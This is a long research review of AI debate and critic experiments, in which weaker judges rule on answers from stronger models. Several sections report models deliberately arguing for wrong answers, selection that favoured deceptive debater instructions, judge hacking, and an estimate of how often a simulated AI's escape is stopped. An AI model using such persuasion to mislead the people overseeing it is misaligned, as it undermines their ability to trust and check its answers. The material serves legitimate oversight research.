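The GPT-4-Turbo debater with best-of-16 sampling had a rating 141 points above that of plain Claude 2.1, so it should win about 69% of debates between them. The team also rated each debater separately for arguing for right answers and for wrong ones. Every debater did better with right answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

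When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right exactly when the copy with the right answer wins. If that copy has an advantage of A points, the Elo formula gives an accuracy of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−A/400)), which is 50% for no advantage, 64% for 100 points and 76% for 200. The judges improved because selection helped the honest side more, since persuasiveness that helped both sides equally would not have changed their accuracy.

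With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness rose. Best-of-N sampling helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, probably because models trained to be honest already argue well for the truth and have more room to improve at arguing against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the advice is right and that judges accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, for an accuracy of 65%. If selection raises these rates to 92% and 75%, accuracy falls to 58.5%, although consultants have become more convincing on both sides. In a debate, the debater arguing for the wrong answer faces an opponent strengthened by the same selection.

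The debate half of this finding calls for caution. The underlying model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, and a stronger model is also a better reader. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, longer ones and fewer invented ones. This better evidence may have made their judges more accurate and, as a by-product, made the debaters more persuasive. Models assigned a wrong answer also tended to concede, which reveals the right answer to the judge. The team chose tempting wrong answers and rewrote its instructions to reduce this, but could not show how debaters without honesty training would behave.

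Debaters' ratings from model judges also only partly predicted how well human judges did. Human judges did worse with debates between weaker models, as expected, but they did about equally badly with debaters rated 79 and −60. In the wider 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, choosing the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy.

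### Quotations, arguments and rounds

Khan and colleagues also ran versions in which the debaters could use only verified quotations, or only their own arguments. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone. The same order held for consultancy. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered this judge's accuracy because it gave the dishonest side a way to explain away the text. The team still used both in its main experiments because the combination is more natural for human readers and closer to real use.

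In debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after one or two rounds as it was later, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after two. The team chose three rounds because a debater needs that many to be criticised and reply. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained on QuALITY, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

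Accuracy did not jump in round two, when a debater can first see what the opponent has written. This suggests that exposing the opponent's errors is not the main benefit. A debater in round one knows which answer the opponent has to defend, so it can attack that answer in advance. But replying to the opponent's actual reasoning, which distinguishes a rebuttal from a second opinion, did not measurably improve these judges' accuracy.

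### Later runs on the same stories

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the 2024 study's public code on 40 questions for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, without best-of-N selection. The judge got 16 questions right (40%) with no help, 33 (82.5%) with debate, 30 when it could question the debaters, and 34 when it could read the story. The gain from debate over no help is far too large to be chance, even in a sample this small.

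When the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge was right 39 times out of 40, more often than when it read the story itself. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge was right only 13 times out of 40, so it usually accepted the consultant's answer. Fleming's table lists average consultancy accuracy as 57.5%, but 52 correct verdicts out of 80 is 65%. The replication confirms that the effect appears without selecting for persuasiveness. However, it uses the original code and the same family of model, so it doesn't test whether a different implementation would give the same result.

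Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, instead used Qwen 2.5 models and their own method of selecting instructions for debaters. They started with 35 short instructions, divided into seven groups such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they ran a tournament, discarded the worse half of each group and had a model write variations on the rest. With the smallest model, the correlation between an instruction's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.892.

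The correlation supports the persuasion result less strongly than it appears to, because the test had only ten questions. It also covers all seven groups, including one in which the researchers deliberately kept the worst instructions, and that wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. In one run, rationality led for most of the tournament, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Selecting for wins can therefore favour dishonest instructions even while accuracy rises. Accuracy can still rise because both sides in these accuracy tests follow the same instruction, and the side with the right answer still has the better material.

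### How much of the gain is delivered evidence

When a judge has not read the story, a critic can help in two ways. It can show that the actor's reasoning is faulty, or it can supply a passage that the judge didn't have. If supplying passages accounts for most of the gain in accuracy (the evidence-delivery explanation), we can infer little from the QuALITY results about how a critic would affect a judge who already has all the facts.

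Consultancy gives a rough way to divide the gain, because a consultant delivers passages without any opposition.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from a consultant | Further gain from an opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 18 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 6 points | 22 points |
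| GPT-4 Turbo, Fleming | 40% | 65% | 82.5% | 25 points | 17.5 points |

Human judges got nearly two thirds of their improvement from a consultant who was wrong half the time. The model judge in the main study got most of its improvement only when an opponent was added. In Fleming's run, where the consultants had not been selected for persuasiveness, a judge from the same model family gained much more from consultancy than the judge in the main study. How much an opponent helps therefore depends heavily on how deceptive the consultant is.

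Even the opponent's share is not all criticism, since the opponent brings quotations too. In the 2023 human data, debate judges saw on average 3.5% of the story and consultancy judges saw 5.8%, yet the debate judges were more accurate, so the amount of text can't be the explanation. The two formats differed in who chose the text. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would expose the lie, and in a debate the opponent has every reason to quote that passage. The error analyses also point to the choice of evidence. In the 2024 study, failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of the human judges' mistakes in consultancies, and the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of their mistakes in debates. In a survey partway through that project, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

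Work outside debate shows that a judge may need only a little of the text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had model judges look for errors in other models' output, with and without the source material. In one case, a system with three retrieved passages about house extensions answered that they did not reveal the cost of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. Given the passages, it pointed to the one that stated a price per square foot. In a wider test, three judges that differed at least tenfold in price scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges found 98% of the errors they found with all of it. A few good quotations could plausibly be almost as useful to a judge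 as a whole story, though no interested party chose the excerpts in this experiment.

If the explanation is right, debate should also stop helping when nothing is hidden from the judge, and the early evidence mostly fits. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten public benchmarks with no hidden text. Debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU. Kenton and colleagues found that on three reading tasks, including QuALITY, debate did better than a judge without the article but not better than a judge who had it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly describes the QuALITY judge as "artificially limited".

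The critic is still useful when the judge cannot see the text, because an opponent with a reason to look for the contradicting passage finds it more reliably than a judge questioning a liar. This provides oversight when the answer depends on documents too long for the judge to read and quotations can be checked. But the benefit comes from the critic's search, and the evidence that its reasoning helps is weak. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, quotations alone worked better than quotations with reasoning.

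That conclusion is provisional for two reasons. First, debaters restricted to quotations may choose different ones from debaters who can also explain them, so removing the arguments from a transcript might not have the same effect as restricting the debaters. Second, nobody repeated the quotation-only test with human judges, who were more accurate than the models under every condition and may benefit more from explanations. In the closest human comparison, from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people the same extracts with and without arguments. The arguments did not help, but those judges had 90 seconds and could not ask questions.

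## Multiple-choice experiments with a less capable judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates with and without a hidden text, which makes their study a good test of the evidence-delivery explanation. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets and made about five million model calls.

### Nine question sets with two options each

| Question set | What only the debaters saw | The two options |
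| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | The story | The right answer and one wrong answer |
| BoolQ | A Wikipedia text | Yes and no |
| GPQA with explanations | An expert's explanation of the right answer | The right answer and one wrong answer |
| GPQA | Nothing | The right answer and one wrong answer |
| MMLU | Nothing | The right answer and one wrong answer |
| TruthfulQA | Nothing | The right answer and one wrong answer |
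| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Nothing | Two short programs, only one of which computes the right number |
| PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | Nothing | A correct chain of reasoning and a copy with statements negated |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | Nothing | The right answer and one wrong answer |

In one GSM8K problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages, which is five. The judge must choose between two Python programs written by a model, without running either. It has all the information it needs, so a debater can only help by explaining what a program does or where it goes wrong.

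Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters and the consultant. Debates had three rounds with a limit of 150 words per turn, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma was the weakest judge, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Small and uneven gains over the judge alone

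Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three kinds of task. Whether it beat the judge alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
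| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

The one positive result in the last column is weak evidence that debate helps. Even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests would still have about a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. But each judge was tested on only 640 questions across the five question sets, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate gives at most a small benefit to judges that are weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

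Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting the second debater see the first one's argument before replying. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters didn't clearly make judges more accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered its accuracy or had no significant effect. The researchers attribute this to weak judges disregarding the debaters' better reasoning when they work through a problem themselves.

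Some of these null results may not hold outside the 2024 setup. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the actor kept a deliberately weakened judge more reliable. The 2024 team found no significant gain from choosing the best of four outputs, but *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which used 2026 models, reports accuracy gains of 20–40% from choosing the best of ten, along with some judge hacking.

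### When one debater chooses its answer

In open debate, one debater defends the answer it believes and the other must defend the alternative. This is the closest multiple-choice setup to a critic attacking an actor's answer, except that the critic can never agree.

Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned debates for this. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and labelled whichever debater had defended that answer as the one that chose it. The transcripts, and therefore the judge's overall accuracy, are essentially the same as in assigned debate, but the relabelling shows how accurate the judge was when the actor was right and when it was wrong. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had argued for the model's own answer.

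The actor chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. When the actor was right, judges did somewhat worse in open debate than in open consultancy, because the critic persuaded them to reject some right answers. When the actor was wrong, judges did much better in open debate. In open consultancy, right and wrong consultants convinced judges about equally.

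The overall result depends on how often the actor is right. If the actor is right 84% of the time, each percentage point the judge loses in accuracy on right answers cancels a gain of 5.25 points on wrong ones. At 88%, it cancels 7.3 points, and at 71%, only 2.4. On the hidden-article questions, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate. On the other questions, the two protocols were roughly equal for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

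An example with invented numbers shows why debate could still be preferable. Take 100 answers, of which 84 are right:

| Protocol | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open consultancy | 95% | 15% | 82.2% | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| Open debate | 85% | 45% | 78.6% | 8.8 | 12.6 |

Debate is 3.6 points less accurate here, but it prevents about a third of the false acceptances. If each false acceptance counts as two errors, debate does slightly better. Kenton and colleagues also give more weight to catching the stronger model's mistakes, so they interpret the open-debate result as favouring debate.

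The critic's task is also hardest on the questions where the judge is most likely to err without it. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average and a weaker judge will struggle with them too.

### Why gains shrink when the judge sees everything

A judge with no hidden text to discover may already know the answer, or may be unable to check the arguments. A simple model separates these two explanations. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of two-option questions and guesses the rest, so that alone it is right k + (1 − k)/2 of the time. With a debate, it gets a share h of the unknown questions right, but the debaters talk it out of a share t of the answers it knew. Then

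gain from debate = (1 − k)(h − 0.5) − kt

A judge that cannot read the story has a k near zero, so it has almost no correct beliefs to lose. Its h can also be high, because quotations are easy to use. The table shows what happens to a more knowledgeable judge if h stays at 70%.

| Judge's accuracy alone | Share of answers it knows (k) | Largest possible gain | Gain disappears if debaters overturn |
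| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 20 points | – |
| 70% | 40% | 12 points | 30% of known answers |
| 90% | 80% | 4 points | 5% of known answers |

If the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one, h falls to 50% and debate can only do harm. This may be what happened to Gemma 7B. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a different problem. It was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew little that it didn't, but one of them always argued against the truth. Carro and colleagues therefore read the 2024 results as a sign that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large.

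An error analysis supports the second explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on PrOntoQA and 12 on TruthfulQA. Each PrOntoQA question states every premise, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it. So a correct objection can fail to persuade the judge even when the judge has all the information needed to check it.

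The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. One mistake was a logical error, and the last involved a question that couldn't be settled without outside information. Half of the mistakes therefore came from ambiguous questions, which would probably trouble a stronger judge too.

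### Training the judge to use debates

Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges had too little practice at judging debates. Developers train language models mostly to answer questions directly, which favors the judge-alone condition, and a little training in judging debates might change the result. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes a test of this idea on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, and each question was reduced to that answer and the correct one.

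The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on 500 GPT-4o debates, each labelled with the right answer. They also trained a "blind" version of each judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. The test used 1,000 other questions, and judges saw each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

| What the judge read | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
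| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only (blind) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own base model | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| Debate between GPT-4o debaters | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The same, with each argument the best of four | 75.2% | 79.75% |

The blind judge is a better baseline than an untrained judge because training teaches more than how to read debates. A model that has seen 500 labelled questions may also have learned how the wrong answers Claude chose tend to differ from the right ones. If the baseline were an untrained judge, that learning would be counted as a benefit of debate. The blind judge could have learned the same differences, so the remaining gain of about six points with best-of-four debates must come from the transcripts. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge reading debates never reached the blind judge's accuracy, whichever model did the debating. This agrees with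 the 2024 finding that debate adds little without training.

It is less clear what the trained judges learned. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 of its 6.25 points from plain debates even when its own base model debated, so most of its improvement didn't require a stronger debater. This is possibly because the transcripts contain worked reasoning, whereas the blind judge learned only to give an answer. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, so its improvement depended on the stronger model.

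With the best-of-four debates, GPT-4o mini also scored within 0.1 percentage points of a blind GPT-4o judge, which scored 79.8%. We would expect this if the judge had learned to detect which answer GPT-4o believed. Models trained to be honest may argue less convincingly for an answer they think is false, which the researchers list as a limitation. A judge that relies on this cue would lose it once the debaters were trained to lie well.

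The benefit also seems to depend on the training data. Judges trained on debates from a mixture of weak and strong debaters showed no gain, perhaps because they learned to ignore the transcripts. Inference-only debates, in which neither the judge nor the debaters are trained, failed on GPQA, which was too small for fine-tuning. The method also requires several hundred questions with known answers, which is an obstacle to using it for oversight because nobody has answers to the hardest questions.

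### Debates about mathematics problems

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tested inference-only debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each problem. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The Claude debaters had a calculator in some runs, but the judge never had one.

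Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. When the model picks its own answer, as in open consultancy, a judge that believes everything can score well. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight. The researchers instead measure how much better a model scores with the judge when it argues for the truth than for the falsehood. The maximum is 2, and 0 means that honesty brings no advantage.

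| Method | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For the judge alone and for debates in which both sides speak at once, these scores convert directly into the average probability the judge assigned to the right answer. That probability was 81% for the judge alone and 85% or 86% with these debates. The gain is similar in size to those on MMLU-Pro and came without any training, but 100 questions are too few to establish a difference of four or five points. Two turns of debate worked about as well as four.

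Consultancy scores were very low, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have lowered the scores. The prompt told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Models giving a single argument received the milder debate prompt, so the two conditions differ in more than the judge's questions.

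### Wider gaps and newer models

These experiments all used only a handful of judges, so it's hard to tell from them how quickly debate fails as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the results of debates among 13 models. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. The debates covered 20 questions from each of TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, and the judge couldn't see the article when a question came with one.

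At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time, the curves give oversight by debate a 51.7% chance of success. The estimate allows for intermediate models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, and every step has to succeed. The same method gives 13.5% for catching a liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding sabotage in code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, which is almost as good as 51.7%, while random play almost never wins the other games.

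That figure is an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart. Within that range, stronger judges did better on three of the four question sets, while stronger debaters were about as easy to judge as weaker ones. On the fourth set, BoolQ, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference. Engels and colleagues take these results as a promising sign that a capable judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. But a stronger judge also knows more of the answers before the debate starts, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it made better use of the debate.

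Tests of weaker judges on MMLU-Pro or GPQA with current models seem scarce. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes debates on 50 MMLU-Pro questions, in which 11 models took turns defending and attacking the official answer. The purpose was to rank the debaters, and the ranking mostly matched their ordinary test scores. The paper doesn't show whether a weaker judge would have been more accurate with the debates than without them.

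The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of question. When Carro and colleagues gave debates to model judges without first prompting them to hold a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The weaker open-source judges became less accurate, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because it was too close in ability to the debaters. This resembles the 2024 pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-source models in place of Gemma 7B. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) likewise reports that debate helps on code, logic and mathematics only if the judge is above a minimum level of ability. Its judges were all weaker than the debaters, so the results can't show whether the benefit disappears when the judge matches them in ability.

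## Experiments in which a critic checks an answer another model wrote

In the multiple-choice experiments, the critic had an alternative answer to defend. When the actor writes its own summary or program, the critic has to work out what is wrong with it, if anything. Researchers first tested this kind of critic as an aid to human reviewers.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Reviewers who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in a summary that a person had written to mislead.

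These critics had to object to every summary, even a perfect one, although the same models could also estimate whether a summary had flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A critic may therefore recognise a bad answer without being able to tell the judge what is wrong with it.

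In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained on people's ratings of its critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so the raters knew of at least one real fault. On programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

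CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. In the other 76%, the reported problem was minor, mistaken or unconvincing.

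The main drawback was that the critics invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues call the rate of invented bugs "still quite high", even after training had reduced it. Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted the comments they didn't believe reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people who wrote critiques without help.

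Catching more bugs doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. In the paper's direct test of accuracy, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled ChatGPT many times to obtain the solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

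### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy with a weaker model as the judge. They used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a model a few pairs of input and output grids, and the model must produce the output grid for a new input. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid counts as correct if every cell matches the official answer.

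The actor wrote an answer. The critic, a copy of the same model, read it, reasoned about it and agreed or disagreed. The two models then gave two rounds of speeches, in which neither could change sides, and the judge ruled on the answer. For comparison, the same judge ruled after open consultancy, after reading the answer and critique without speeches, and after reading the answer alone. None of the models was trained for these roles.

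| Task | Actor and critic | Judge | Actor solves | Judge solves | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
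| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

On the last two pairs, the study could reliably detect only gains of about three to five points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges score higher on it when they divide their verdicts more evenly, and judges that hear only a consultant tend to accept the answer. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge gains nothing by splitting its guesses evenly. Debate still produced gains of between 13 and 14.3 points on the three successful pairs.

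The judge's prompt made a bigger difference. The original prompt for code told the judge to distrust the actor's defence of its answer and to work through a test of its own. This sometimes led the judge to invent bugs. It rejected one correct program because it claimed that a line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line above prevents this. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. Debate's advantage fell from 14.1 to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that had lowered the consultancy score.

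Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the logic puzzles with a simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated in the same way. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four conditions, partly because the judge more often wrote its verdict in an unreadable format. Debate still gave that judge no advantage.

The researchers also tried Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, so the actor, critic and judge were all the same model. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to 1.9 with the simpler one, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage shrank because the better judge scored higher after consultancy, while the score after debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 for both judges and both prompts.

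### Which errors the critic prevented

On the three successful pairs, debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Each cell below gives the rate after consultancy, then the rate after debate.

| Actor and judge | False acceptances, share of all answers | False acceptances, share of wrong answers | False rejections, share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
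| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 16.0% → 8.7% | 61% → 33% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 18.3% → 8.3% | 49% → 22% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 27.7% → 18.5% | 70% → 47% | 2.5% → 0.8% |

The paper reports that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. As a share of wrong answers, they fell by about 23 to 28 points. The second range is approximate because the Gemini actor's answers were not always the same in both conditions. The Opus judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers it was given.

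Consultancy caused part of this problem. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, it falsely rejected 21.0% of all answers and falsely accepted 16.0%. The false rejections occurred because it often failed to recognise a correct grid. The consultant's explanations almost eliminated them but raised false acceptances to 27.7%. With a critique instead, the judge falsely rejected 0.8% and falsely accepted 19.2%. Compared with no arguments, the critic helped this judge mainly by confirming correct answers. It helped the Qwen3.5-35B judge more in the way critics are usually expected to, by cutting false acceptances from 17.0% to 7.9%.

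### Mathematics and the answer-only baseline

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics, with 721 to 745 problems for each of three model pairs. That makes eight combinations of task and models. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each condition.

| Task and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
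| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count five successes in eight combinations, which leaves three failures, but their text mentions only two. The new successes are the Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B judges on mathematics, and both look weaker when compared with the same judge seeing only the answer. The gpt-oss-20B judge scored 6.4 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but no higher than with the answer alone. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 15.5 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but only 4.9 points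 higher than with the answer alone. Debate improved noticeably on both baselines in only four of the eight combinations.

Mathematics problems with a single final answer are also an awkward test of criticism. In one pilot debate, the actor wrongly answered 300 to a problem about handing out candies to 25 students. The critic confirmed the arithmetic but didn't question the actor's reading of the problem. In another, the final number was right but depended on a step neither model had proved, and the critic approved it anyway. Scoring by the final number counts the second critic as a success. Elasky and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving mathematics out in the preprint.

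### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern on code and logic with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is with the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of repeating it.

Every actor model in the study was better at checking answers than at finding them. The models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but classified between 76% and 91% of answers correctly. This was equally true on the pairs where debate failed, so it can't explain why debate worked on some pairs and not others. A judge may also find checking easier than solving, in which case the critic adds nothing.

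The difference between critic and judge predicts the results much better. The critic's scores in this table are calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's right and wrong verdicts.

| Critic and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge, answer only | Judge, answer and critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
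| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the critique brought the judge up to about the critic's level. In the last pair, the critic was about six points worse than the judge.

The table also implies that, on the successful pairs, anyone who ignored the judge and took the critic's word would have done almost as well. But the critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead.

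When critics erred, they usually agreed with a wrong answer. They invented flaws in 1% to 3% of right answers on grid puzzles and 4% to 16% on code. Elasky and colleagues think that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that cannot run it, while a false rule for a puzzle can be checked against several worked examples. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that reduces a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. The actor pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its trace.

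### Checking the objection or repeating it

The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts to find out what judges did with a critique. A judge counted as checking if it did some work of its own, such as tracing the program, deriving the puzzle's rule or constructing a counterexample. The table shows how often judges checked when their verdict was correct.

| Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
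| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges that benefited from a critic kept checking after they read the critique, while the other two often stopped, as if the critique had made further checking unnecessary. The difference is too large for moderate measurement error to explain, but one model produced all the ratings, and the researchers had not compared them with human ratings.

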